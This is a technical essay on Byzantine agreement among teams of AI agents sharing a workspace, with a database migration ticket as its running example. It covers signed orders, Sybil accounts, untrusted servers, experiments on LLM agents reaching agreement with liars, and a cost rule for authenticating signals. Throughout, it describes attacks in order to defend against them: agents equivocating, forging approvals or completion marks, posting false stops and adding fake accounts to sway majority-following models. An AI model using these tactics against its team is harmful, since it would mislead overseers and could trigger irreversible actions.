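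### Signed orders

The ring proof relies on imitation, so signatures invalidate it. To make A₁ and B₁ believe they are in an ordinary team, a lying C has to imitate A₂, whose order is "hold". If A signs its orders, C would have to forge A's signature on an order that A never gave.

Signatures therefore let two honest agents agree even if a third lies. If A signs "deploy" for B and "hold" for C, B and C exchange the two orders. Only A could have signed both, so they know that A has equivocated, or sent conflicting orders, and both fall back on "hold". If B is the liar, it can't forge A's signature on a different order, so C follows the order it received from A.

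When there may be several liars, a single exchange is not enough. Dolev and Strong (1983), in *Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement*, solved this case with f + 1 rounds. Lenzen, Loss and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Consensus in the Partially Authenticated Setting*, describe the procedure, which for ticket 17 works like this:

1. In round 1, A signs its order and sends it to everyone.
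2. In each later round, an agent that has just accepted a new order adds its own signature and sends the order to the others.
3. An order that arrives in round k counts only if it has signatures from k different agents, starting with A's.
4. After round f + 1, an agent that has accepted exactly one order follows it. An agent with no order, or more than one, holds.

Suppose A and B are liars, C and D are honest, and the procedure has three rounds. A sends a signed "deploy" order to C and D, and a signed "hold" order only to B. B then tries to show the "hold" order to C but not to D.

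| When B sends "hold" to C | What C does | Result |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Round 2 | C accepts the order, which has two signatures, adds its own and sends it to D in round 3. | C and D both have two orders, so both hold. |
| Round 3 | C refuses the order because it has only two signatures. | C and D both have only "deploy", so both deploy. |

If the procedure had ended after round 2, C would have held because it had two orders, while D would have deployed. The extra round prevents this because any order an agent accepts in the last round has f + 1 signatures, so at least one signer is honest and has already sent the order to everyone.

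Dolev and Strong also proved that no method can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds, whatever information the participants exchange. With ten agents, up to three of them liars, that means four rounds. These rounds can be short because the harness can check signatures and forward orders without calling the model. Their method requires a known limit on how long a round takes and, as Decentralized Thoughts (2019) notes, a public-key system that lets participants check one another's signatures.

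### Where signatures stop helping

With signatures and predictable delays, broadcast works with any number of liars, but consensus still needs an honest majority. Suppose A and B want to deploy, C and D want to hold, and up to two of the four may be liars. A and B can't rule out that C and D are the liars, in which case validity requires A and B to deploy. By the same reasoning, C and D have to hold. If all four are honest, they fail to agree. Signatures don't prevent this because every vote is validly signed.

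If a majority of agents are honest, each agent can broadcast its opinion using Dolev and Strong's method. All honest agents then have the same list of opinions and adopt the majority opinion.

Unpredictable delays raise the requirement to 3f + 1 again, even with signatures. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1984) studies systems in which delays may be long at first but eventually stay within a limit. Suppose B wants to deploy, C wants to hold, and A is a liar. A sends B a signed vote to deploy and C a signed vote to hold, while messages between B and C are slow. B can't wait for C forever, because C may have crashed. As far as B can tell, every honest agent wants to deploy, so it runs the migration. C has seen only votes to hold, so it holds. The delayed messages eventually prove that A lied, but they arrive after B's database has changed.

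Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic method can guarantee consensus if delays have no limit and even one participant may crash. *Problème du Consensus dans le Modèle Homonyme* (Tran-The, 2013) summarises this result. The other participants cannot tell a slow participant from a crashed one, and some unlucky timing can always keep them undecided. Some practical systems still preserve agreement at all times but make progress only when delays settle down. Others make random choices, which end the indecision with very high probability.

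| Setting | Requirement | Liars that ten agents can tolerate |
| :- | :- | :- |
| No signatures, predictable delays | n > 3f | 3 |
| Signed broadcast, predictable delays | None | Any number |
| Signed consensus, predictable delays | n > 2f | 4 |
| Consensus with delays that eventually settle, signed or unsigned | n > 3f | 3 |
| Deterministic consensus with no limit on delays | Impossible if one participant may crash | 0 |

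These figures for signatures assume that every agent has a key. Lenzen and colleagues worked out what happens when only some do. With predictable delays, ten agents without keys can reach consensus despite three liars. Giving keys to eight of them doesn't raise that number, but giving keys to nine raises it to four. Fewer keys are enough to help broadcast, where ten agents can tolerate six liars if the sender and four others have keys.

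### Unsigned messages still have a known sender

In their results for unsigned messages, Lamport et al. and Pease et al. both assume that the receiver of a message knows who sent it. Without this assumption, the method for four agents fails, because B could send C one report as B and another as D. "Unsigned" means only that C can't prove to anyone else what B told it.

A comment thread satisfies this assumption if every agent has its own account and the platform shows which account posted each comment, but a text file in which agents type their own names doesn't. Lamport and colleagues mention two ways to satisfy it, a fixed line between each pair of participants or a signature on every message.

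A workspace where nobody can tell who wrote what is weaker than the unsigned model. Delporte-Gallet and colleagues cite a proof that consensus is impossible among fully anonymous participants, even when message delays are predictable and only one participant lies. If nine honest agents vote to deploy, the tenth can post nine votes to hold, and the honest agents can't tell those votes from the votes of nine more agents.

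Names don't solve this if one principal can have any number of them. All the bounds count participants, so ten accounts can tolerate three liars without signatures only if a different principal controls each account. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), argues that without a central authority, one participant can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. For example, the agents could limit an attacker to one account per machine by giving every account, at the same moment, a computing task that uses a whole machine, but an attacker with ten machines would still pass as ten participants. The test works only if everyone has similar resources and the participants coordinate their checks.

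AI agents make such tests even less useful, because one person can start many copies of a model and each copy can do whatever work the test requires. In a private workspace, the administrator who issues the accounts can serve as Douceur's central authority.

### Ten agents behind three accounts

In many teams, several agents share each account. Delporte-Gallet and colleagues analysed this case, assuming that a liar can't change its account name. With predictable message delays and no signatures, reaching consensus despite up to f liars requires more than 3f different account names, however many agents there are. One liar can send everything that the honest users of its account would have sent, so others can trust an account only as much as its least trustworthy user.

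Ten agents sharing three accounts therefore can't tolerate even one liar. They could tolerate one if they had a fourth account, and three if each agent had its own.

If delays are unpredictable, the number of accounts that n agents need to tolerate f liars rises to more than (n + 3f)/2. Ten agents then need at least seven accounts to tolerate one liar. Because the requirement grows with n, adding honest agents without adding accounts can make consensus impossible. With four accounts and one liar, four agents can reach consensus but five can't.

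This happens because agents have to decide after hearing from only some accounts. In the method that Delporte-Gallet and colleagues describe, any two sets of accounts large enough to settle a decision must overlap in at least one account that has a single, honest user. An overlap in a shared account isn't enough, because its honest users may have received different messages and may support different decisions.

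Additional information or restrictions can make three accounts more useful. The figures below are for predictable delays.

| What the team adds | Liars that ten agents behind three accounts can tolerate |
| :- | -: |
| Nothing | 0 |
| Each account signs its messages with its own key | 1 |
| Every agent knows that the accounts have four, three and three users | 2 |
| Each liar can send only one message to each recipient per round, and recipients count identical messages | 2 |

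With signatures, *Homonyms with forgeable identifiers* requires more than f + k names, where k is the number of accounts whose signatures liars can produce. A liar can always sign for its own account, so k is at least 1 when there is one liar. If that liar also steals another account's key, k rises to 2 and the guarantee no longer holds.

Knowing how many users share each identifier helps because it makes extra messages suspicious. *Byzantine Agreement with Homonyms in Synchronous Systems* (Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and Tran-The, 2012) gives the exact condition for reaching agreement when these numbers are known. For example, ten users split four, three and three across three identifiers satisfy it when two of them are liars.

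The limit on messages is hard to enforce on a platform that knows only the account, because the platform can't tell whether four messages came from four agents or from one. A program that receives each agent's messages over a separate connection could enforce the limit, but it could as easily add the agent's name to each message, and ten named agents could tolerate three liars. The limit is more useful for describing unreliable models in honest harnesses. Delporte-Gallet and colleagues note that a malfunctioning participant may send wrong messages without being able to send extra ones.

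### A platform that puts writes in order

Most of these results concern participants that send one another private messages. A trusted platform makes the problem much easier because it can show everyone the same comments in the same order, each labeled with the account that posted it. If A posts "deploy" on ticket 17, B and C read the same comment, so A can't tell B one thing and C another.

The impossibility result of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson doesn't apply either. If the platform offers a version-checked write, the first decision it accepts can be final even if other agents crash. But the platform has to be both honest and available. That is a strong assumption, though most projects already rely on it for their code.

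A vote on such a platform still needs a rule for when to stop counting. If B counts the votes at 10:00 and C counts them at 10:05, they may get different results from the same thread. An honest majority is enough if the platform's clock sets a deadline that every honest agent can meet. If there is no such deadline, agents can count only the first n − f votes, because up to f of the n participants may never post.

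Ten agents with up to three liars among them would count the first seven votes, at least four of which would be honest. With up to four liars, they could count only six votes, and four of those might be lies. Honest votes are certain to outnumber lies only if n − f > 2f, which again gives n > 3f. The platform prevents equivocation, but the agents must still decide without the missing votes.

Agents that run on language models can also read the same line and disagree about what it means. Lamport and colleagues describe a similar problem in hardware, where a faulty device can send several processors a signal over one wire that is so weak that some read it as 0 and others as 1. If A posts "should be fine to deploy once the tests look good", B may deploy while C waits for more tests. Votes should therefore use a few fixed words that the harness can parse without calling the model.

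### Entries that their authors can change

Equivocation becomes possible again if authors can edit their posts. Suppose A posts "tests passed" on ticket 17, and B reads it and deploys. A then changes the comment to "tests failed" before C reads it. Unless the platform keeps an edit history, B can't prove what A wrote.

*You can lie but not deny* (Hu and Toueg, 2025) studies this problem for shared storage in which each participant has places that everyone can read but only it can write to, so readers always know who wrote an entry. But a liar can write a value, let one participant read it, then erase it and deny having written it. A signature would solve this, because the reader could keep the signed value and show it to others.

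Hu and Toueg designed three kinds of storage that offer such protection without signatures:

| Kind | How it works | What a liar can still do |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Verifiable | The author writes a value and can sign it in a separate step. Readers can check whether it did. | Leave a value unsigned after others have read it |
| Authenticated | Writing a value also signs it, in one atomic step. | Write several different values, one after another |
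| Sticky | The first value stays forever. | Write a false value |

In each case, once one honest reader has confirmed a value, every honest reader that checks later also confirms it. The sticky kind is the right one for votes, because ordinary signatures don't stop an agent from signing "deploy" and later signing "hold". A platform can get the same effect by refusing edits and counting only the first vote from each account.

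If the platform offers only editable entries, the agents can implement these kinds of storage themselves, as long as n > 3f. Hu and Toueg prove that, with three or more participants, no method without signatures can tolerate more faulty agents than this.

Agents can replace a signature by acting as witnesses for one another. Tran-The uses a message-based version of this idea, which Srikanth and Toueg introduced. With four separately named agents, at most one of them a liar, an agent repeats "A said deploy" if it heard this from A directly or from two witnesses. It accepts the statement once three agents have repeated it. At least two of those three are honest, so every other honest agent will hear the statement from two witnesses and repeat it. Hu and Toueg had to develop a different method for shared storage because messages arrive only eventually, whereas a reader of shared storage needs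 an answer already consistent with earlier reads.

### Two histories from one server

A dishonest platform can show different agents different histories. If M posts a stop on ticket 17, the platform can show it to A and hide it from B, even if every record B receives has a valid signature. Separate copies of a repository can also differ without any dishonesty, because each agent sees only what it has fetched.

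*Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) describes a file system built for servers that users don't trust. It provides fork consistency, meaning users can detect any deception by the server as long as they see one another's changes.

Suppose every record on ticket 17 includes a signed hash of the history its author has read. The server hides M's stop from B, and B then posts "deploying now". If the server passes this record on to A, the hash shows A that B hadn't seen the stop. The server can't change the hash because it can't forge B's signature. To avoid detection, it has to hide all of B's later records from A, and all of A's from B.

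The two agents can expose the split by comparing their newest hashes through any channel that the server doesn't control. But fork consistency doesn't prevent the first wrong action, because B may deploy as soon as it reads the incomplete history, before any comparison. Before a step that is hard to undo, B should compare hashes with somebody through such a channel, or ask M directly whether the approval still stands.

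### Ten copies of one model

A company could run 3f + 1 servers instead of trusting one, and tolerate f bad ones. *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, a set of MIT lecture notes, discusses whether this would satisfy a customer who isn't sure that the company installs security updates, locks its machine room or employs honest people. Any one of these failings could leave all the servers corrupt.

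Teams of AI agents have the same problem when all the agents run the same model. The bounds hold as long as no more than f participants fail at once, even if their failures are correlated. But the right choice of f depends heavily on whether failures are independent.

Suppose each of ten agents has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a migration, and the system can tolerate three faulty agents. If the agents err independently, the chance that four or more do so is about 0.1%. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance is 5%, about fifty times higher. Even if they share a mistake on only 0.5% of migrations, that is about five times as likely as four or more independent errors.

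Copies of one model are likely to fail together because they have the same training and often receive the same instructions and read the same ticket. Carlini's 16 agents were writing a compiler, and when they used it to compile the Linux kernel, they all got stuck on the same compiler bug. A hidden instruction that misleads one reviewer may well mislead the rest, and the signatures would then correctly show that ten different agents had approved the migration.

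Using different models should help, though it doesn't guarantee independence. In the experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues, one version of the attack worked on all 18 models when another agent sent it. Agents that look at different evidence may add more protection. One could read the migration, another could run it on a copy of the database, and an ordinary program could check that the tables still contain the expected data. The program wouldn't follow an instruction hidden in the ticket, although it may have bugs.

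## Experiments on agreement among language-model agents

The bounds on Byzantine agreement hold for groups whose honest members follow a suitable procedure exactly. A language model told to "reach agreement with the others" has no such procedure. It reads what the others have written and decides each time what to write next. Researchers have tested how well this works, mostly in simple games where the only task is to agree.

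### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one. No agent gained anything from a particular number being chosen. Each round, every agent proposed a number with a short explanation that all the others could read, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all the honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

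Without liars, an ordinary program could win in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number. The models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, succeeded in fewer than half of 600 games.

| Games without liars | Valid agreement |
| :- | -: |
| All games | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that there may be liars | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, told that there are none | 75.4% |
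| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four liars to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran 25 games per setting. A single liar made the success rate collapse. The groups mostly ran out of rounds and rarely settled on a bad number, so the liars damaged liveness far more than safety. Up to three liars among the eight honest agents is within the strictest classical bound, so a suitable program would still have reached agreement.

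Part of the stalling may come from the game itself. With four liars among twelve agents, a two-thirds vote to stop takes eight votes, so every honest agent has to vote to stop in the same round. The honest agents' instructions were also inconsistent. They said that to win, "ALL agents must propose the SAME value", which a liar can always prevent, but elsewhere they said that only the honest agents had to match. An agent that took the "ALL agents" requirement literally would have kept voting to continue. The experiment shows that these models don't find a reliable procedure on their own, but a clearer stopping rule might have improved the figures.

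### Stronger models agree more often

Both Qwen models are small, and a model's ability makes a large difference to whether groups agree. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) had groups of agents choose between two equally good options. One agent at a time, picked at random, saw everyone's current choice and chose again. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

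For most models, the chance that an agent picks the first option roughly follows

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the first option's lead as a share of the group, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 30 of 50 agents favour the first option, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 0.5 then picks that option 55% of the time, and an agent with β = 3.75 picks it 82% of the time. N agents agree reliably only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents. Larger groups need a higher β, but for most models β falls as the group grows. Each model therefore has a group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimate this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

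A newer experiment, *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026), gave agents conflicting interests. It placed 36 agents in a network where each could see only its neighbours, and they had 50 rounds to agree on red or blue. Half earned 20 pence if red won and 15 if blue did, the other half earned the reverse, and nobody earned anything without unanimity. In the six arrangements that all the models played, GPT-5.6-sol agents agreed in 129 of 180 games, while six older open-weight models agreed in a total of 2 of 1,080. Some of these older models did much better when every message went to the whole group. Qwen 2.5 3B, the smallest, then agreed in all 30 games.

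GPT-5.6-sol agents readily gave up their preferred colour when their neighbours disagreed, and their messages passed on what agents further away had chosen. They still often failed to agree in one kind of network, made of nine tight clusters of four with few links between them. They never agreed there without messages, and they agreed in 18 of 30 games when neighbours could exchange messages. An agent whose whole cluster is red has little reason to switch, even if the next cluster is blue. A comment thread that everyone reads avoids this problem, but agents that see only their own team's tickets could get stuck in the same way.

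Jones and colleagues included no liars, so their results don't show how a strong model copes with them. Skill at following a majority also doesn't mean that current models coordinate well in general. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark where agents defuse simulated bombs, GPT-5.6-Luna solved 90% when one agent had all the information and tools, but only 41% when these were split among three agents. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.8 Flash failed mostly because of poor communication, usually because the team never settled on a shared code.

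### Six malicious agents out of seven

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, seems to suggest the opposite. It reported that groups of seven agents still performed well with six malicious members, although the classical bound without signatures allows only two. On ten school mathematics questions, the group's majority answer was right 70–90% of the time, depending on which agents could talk to each other.

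The appendix explains much of this. The "malicious" agents were a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the same helpful instructions as the honest agent, GPT-4o mini. Zheng and colleagues had chosen questions that the weaker model tended to get wrong, but it still often got them right. In the fully connected group, 44 of the 70 answers given before discussion were correct. The honest agent gave only ten of the 70, so the six "malicious" agents answered at least 34 of their 60 correctly.

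A second, harder experiment used two versions of Llama, and at first only the one honest agent was right. The group still ended with the correct answer to all ten questions. A small classifier used each model's internal state to estimate how likely the model's answer was to be correct, and the agents adopted the answer with the highest estimate. This works if every agent reports its estimate honestly, as the weaker models did.

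Even with real liars, such a result would not contradict the theorem, because an honest agent can solve a mathematics problem alone, however many liars there are. The theorem concerns choices with no independently correct answer. Suppose the agents in ticket 17 have to run the migration at the same time, either 14:00 or 15:00. Neither time is correct in itself, so B needs to know which one the other honest agents will choose, and liars can mislead B about that.

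The extreme case of six also provides little evidence about agreement, since the classical conditions cover only honest agents, and a single honest agent has no other to disagree with. Zheng and colleagues measured resistance to bad advice, which is useful in its own right. Many decisions in a workspace involve both resisting bad advice and reaching agreement. B can check whether the tests pass by running them, however many comments claim otherwise, but who should deploy, and when, depends on the other agents.

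### Who scores the answers

Zheng and colleagues let each agent report its own confidence, which gives a liar an easy opening. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the method with liars that repeated a weak model's answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. They compared it with their own method, in which the receiver does the scoring:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
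2. It reads its neighbours' answers and scores them itself, ignoring any confidence they report.
3. It discards up to F answers that score below its own, starting with the worst. F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours it expects.
4. It revises its answer using the rest, then repeats the process for a set number of rounds.

The table shows how often most of the non-lying agents ended with the right answer, in fully connected groups of seven.

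| Test and strongest model | Liars | Sender reports confidence | Receiver scores answers |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Common-sense questions, GPT-5 | 1 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25 mathematics, GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 10.0% | 93.3% |

The last row is the best evidence here on a strong model facing liars, but the four GPT-5.6-sol agents had answered every question correctly before they talked to anyone. Receiver-side scoring limited the damage from talking to liars, but not talking would have been better and used fewer model calls. With seven agents and six rounds, the method needs 91 model calls per question.

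Lee and colleagues assume that each question has a correct answer, and the filter helps only if agents can recognise that answer. An overconfident agent may discard good answers and keep its own mistake. The researchers also assume a fixed network in which no agent has more than F unreliable neighbours, and they tested only one kind of lying agent.

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) assign answering and judging to different agents. Workers answer independently, and evaluators score every answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. A program combines each answer's scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. A minority of extreme scores can shift this point only by a limited amount. The answer with the best combined score is selected.

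This method got 71 of 100 questions right, compared with 64 and 50 for two schemes that vote on a single leader's answer. The gap depends heavily on Jo and Park's assumption that the leader would offer the answer about a third or halfway down the ranking, because they didn't run those two votes. In one worked example with eight honest evaluators, a correct answer won with up to six dishonest ones. With seven, the dishonest worker's answer won, although most evaluators were still honest.

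The honest evaluators made mistakes too. In the same example, a wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0, while two correct ones received 80.4 and 55.6. The geometric median protects against a few dishonest evaluators but can't correct an error that most evaluators share.

### Letting code run the protocol

M could ask ten agents to discuss ticket 17 until they agree whether to deploy, or ask each agent for one word, "deploy" or "hold", and have the harnesses run a proven protocol on the answers. Only the second arrangement gets the protocol's guarantees, because the harness code follows the procedure regardless of how the models reason. The models still supply the opinions, and a misled model counts as one of the f faulty participants.

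In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), fifteen honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B played a version of the number game against a varying number of liars. In some games, ordinary code first removed the highest and lowest proposals, as many from each end as there were liars, and the model read only the rest.

| Liars added to 15 honest agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
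| -: | -: | -: |
| 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 | 30% | 100% |

Each figure comes from only ten games, but 30-game runs also gave close to 100% agreement with the filter. The classical bound would allow seven liars, but the unaided models failed with far fewer. The filter doesn't need the exact number of liars: it raised agreement from 60% to 100% when it was set to expect six and there were none. The liars in these games pushed towards 0 or 50, the kind of extreme values the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a subtler liar could propose numbers within the honest range. The model still chose each new number, so the filter does not guarantee agreement.

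Code is also useful for deciding when to stop. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that agents often revise their answers after reading their peers' reasoning, so their answers may all match only briefly. A program can close the vote when they do, or give up. The protocol in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) accepts a result only if at least 2f + 1 signers agree on it, and otherwise aborts. In 6,000 recorded tasks, the experiments never triggered the abort for too few signers, because the simulated liars always signed.

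When any decision will do, a random choice may be enough to settle conflicts that agents can't resolve themselves. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents sometimes chose the same goal and had to decide which of them would take it. Five of seven models agreed in the first round in over 90% of conflicts. The two Llama models did so in 71% and 61%, and code settled 9.3% and 16.3% of their conflicts at random. Code could do the same when two agents in a repository want the same ticket and can't agree who should take it.

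*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) describes a loop in which two models exchange diagnoses until they agree or reach the last round. The proof rules out deadlock between them but can't guarantee that a model call will return, so such a loop needs a time limit as well as a limit on rounds.

Language models can help write agreement protocols. *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness whose agents designed and implemented a new protocol for keeping copies of a database consistent, and proved the design safe in the proof checker Lean. The work took about 24 hours and an estimated $199 of model use. The protocol handles crashes and slow networks but not participants that lie, and no model takes part in the agreement once the protocol is running. The harness also found four previously unreported safety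 flaws in existing protocols, which is a good reason to prefer a machine-checked proof.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) points out that even a proven protocol will execute a valid command to delete the only usable backup. Discussion among agents does not prevent bad decisions either. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models change their confidence in a claim after receiving a peer's view, then simulated groups of 10,000 agents that behave this way. In simulations based on four of the models, groups became confident of false claims because each exchange raised confidence slightly, whether or not the claim was true. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do better.

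### Experiments with fixed names

All the main experiments give agents stable identities by construction.

| Experiment | What fixes the agents' identities |
| :- | :- |
| Berdoz and colleagues | The simulator doesn't let liars pose as other agents or send different messages to different agents. |
| Anand and Pappas | Every proposal carries its sender's ID. |
| Jones and colleagues | Each agent has a number and a fixed place in the network. |
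| Zheng and colleagues | Each group has seven set members. |
| Lee and colleagues | Neighbours never change, and at most F of them are unreliable. |
| Jo and Park | Agents have signing keys and belong to set groups, each with an honest majority. |

The results therefore provide little evidence about an open comment thread, where C can use somebody else's name or several accounts. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes giving new identities very little weight in votes, but the small weights add up unless the system also limits how fast new identities can join.

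The tendency to follow a majority, which helps strong models agree, also makes fake accounts more effective. Suppose 30 of 50 agents want to hold the migration and 20 want to deploy. By De Marzo and colleagues' formula, an agent with β = 3.75 chooses "hold" 82% of the time. If C adds 20 fake accounts that vote to deploy, the thread shows 40 votes to deploy and 30 to hold, and the agent chooses "hold" only about a quarter of the time if β stays the same.

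Agents may also be willing to use entries that don't name their author. In experiments by Abrahamsson and colleagues, where entries in the shared store were unnamed, agents read one another's entries in 493 of the 501 runs in which they had the chance. These agents were using intermediate results rather than counting votes, and nobody had planted false entries. But GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's entry in all 50 runs when their instructions included the sentence "check your workspace again before submitting", and in only one run when that sentence was left out.

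## Deciding which signals to authenticate

In the experiments by Abrahamsson and colleagues, agents readily used entries whose author they didn't know. Often this does no harm. A team that verified every note on ticket 17, the database migration, would spend most of that effort on notes that, if false, could waste a few minutes at worst. But if it verified nothing, anyone able to post in the thread could approve the migration.

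### Four questions and a rule

Four questions help to decide what a signal needs:

- **What can a forgery cause?** A false note may send an agent down the wrong path for ten minutes. A false approval may delete customer data.
- **Can the recipient check the fact itself?** B doesn't have to believe that the tests pass, because it can run them.
- **Can somebody undo the action?** M can discard a branch, but restoring a deleted column may be impossible.
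- **Do order or freshness matter?** If so, proof of who wrote the words is not enough.

The answers to the first three questions go into a simple rule. Authenticate a signal when

p × L × (1 − d) > c

Here p is the chance that a given signal is a forgery, L is the loss if the recipient believes it, d is the chance that another check catches it in time, and c is the cost of authenticating the signal. The left side is the team's expected loss from leaving the signal unauthenticated.

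Only forgeries that authentication would stop count towards p, so a false message that B was misled into signing does not. The cost c includes computing time, key management and the occasional refusal of a genuine signal, for example because a key expired overnight. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise warns that securing agents can make them harder to use.

The numbers below are illustrative.

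| | Progress note | Approval of the migration |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Chance of a forgery (p) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss if believed (L) | $20 | $50,000 |
| Chance that another check catches it (d) | 50% | 20% |
| Expected loss per signal | $0.01 | $40 |
| Cost of authentication (c) | $0.05 | $2 |
| Authenticate? | No | Yes |
| Value of p at which the answer changes | 1 in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |

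The last row is the most useful because M doesn't need to know p exactly, only to judge whether it is above or below c / (L × (1 − d)). A team that makes ten approvals per working day would take about eight years to reach 20,000, so leaving approvals unverified makes sense only if M expects less than one forgery in that time.

### Why p is hard to estimate

A clean record is weak evidence that forgeries are rare. If a team has had no forgeries in n approvals, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1 in 20,000, the team would need 60,000 approvals without a forgery, which would take 24 years.

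Even that calculation treats forgeries like equipment failures, which happen at a steady rate. An attacker chooses when to act, so the chance of a forgery may be close to zero for years and close to one on the day somebody has a reason to get a bad migration approved. It also depends on the team's own choices, since leaving approvals unverified encourages people to forge them.

The value of d has the same weakness, because attackers can look for forgeries that the other checks miss. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that tested eight defences against attacks adapted to them, and the attacks succeeded about half the time. Those defences were meant to stop hidden instructions, not forged approvals, but a check that has caught every past forgery may do just as badly against one designed to evade it.

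Published research can show that an attack is possible, but not how often anyone tries it on a private repository. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*. Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by 3.9 to 1, and the reviewers gave the papers an average of only 2.9 out of 5 for real-world applicability.

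For irreversible actions, it is therefore safer to ignore p and ask what would happen if somebody forged the signal once. If the team couldn't accept the result, it should authenticate the signal. The formula is more useful for notes and other minor signals, where even a pessimistic guess at p gives a small expected loss.

The rule can also mislead a team that applies it to one signal at a time. Once M's approvals are hard to forge, C may do better to forge the "all tests passed" line that M reads before approving. The loss from a false completion mark then includes the bad approval it may lead to.

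### The signals on ticket 17

The table applies the four questions to everything that might appear on ticket 17. "Account" means the platform shows which account posted the signal. "Own key" means a key or account that no agent can use.

| Signal | Atomic write? | Origin | Freshness | Who has authority | Several approvers? |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Progress note | No | A typed name will do | A date helps | Anyone | No |
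| Claim | Yes | Account | Expiry and fencing token | Any agent on the team | No |
| Completion mark | Yes, to refuse a former holder | Not needed if readers run the tests | Version tested | The claim's holder, unless readers run the tests | No |
| Release of another agent's claim | Yes | Account | Must name the lease it ends | M or the scheduler | No |
| Instruction | If it must run only once | Account, if it goes beyond the agent's task | Expiry | Whoever may order that action | No |
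| Approval | Yes, so that it works only once | M's own key | Hash of the migration and expiry | M | For the riskiest changes |
| Stop | No | Account for a short pause, own key for a longer one | Time and task | Any team member for a short pause, M for a longer one | No |
| Resume | Yes | M's own key | Must name the stop it lifts | M | If the approval needed several |
| Change of membership or keys | Yes | Administrators' own keys | Version number that only rises | Administrators | Yes |

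Completion marks and approvals look alike in a comment thread but need different treatment, because whether a task is done doesn't depend on who says so. When agent B posts "B: done", agent A can run the tests instead of verifying the author. Testing also catches honest mistakes, which a signature would not. The tests have to cover the requirement, and the agent that did the work must not be able to change them. If nobody can test the result, or testing takes a week, the author's identity matters again.

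An approval has no such fact to check. The migration isn't approved until M approves it, and no test can show whether M did. A could examine the migration and find it sound, but this would replace M's judgement with A's. A can verify only that the decision came from M and applies to this version.

A false claim does little harm if the lease expires. But C can block a ticket indefinitely if it can keep renewing its claim, so the platform should at least identify the account that holds it. If C can release another agent's claim, it can take the ticket while that agent is still working. A release also has to name the lease it ends. Otherwise, a delayed message meant to end A's lease, number 33, could end B's lease, number 34.

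Many instructions need no verification because the agent is already allowed to carry them out. If an unknown author writes "please fix the typo in the README", A can treat the line as a suggestion and check whether the typo exists. An instruction to send the customer table to an outside address needs a verified author with the right to order that, and A's permissions should block the transfer in any case.

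Changes to membership or keys should have the strictest authentication, since anyone who can add a key to the list can then sign every other kind of signal. Suppose each of three administrators has a 2% chance per year of having their key stolen. If any one of them can change the list, an attacker's chance of getting in that year is about 5.9%. If two have to sign, it falls to about 0.12%, assuming the thefts are independent. Requiring all three would lower it further, but then one lost key would block every change, including its own replacement.

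### When to obey an unverified stop

A stop differs from an approval because doubt about its author is a poor reason to ignore it. Suppose A is about to run the migration and reads "stop", with no name. Obeying a false stop would leave the agents idle for an hour, at a cost of $100. Ignoring a genuine one could cost $50,000. If q is the chance that the stop is genuine, A should obey when

q × 50,000 > (1 − q) × 100

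This holds whenever q is above about 0.2%. A should therefore stop even if it is 99% sure that the line is fake.

That reasoning holds for a single line but fails as a policy. If every stop takes effect, C can post one each hour and ticket 17 will never finish. After 500 false stops, the team has lost as much as it would have by ignoring one genuine stop.

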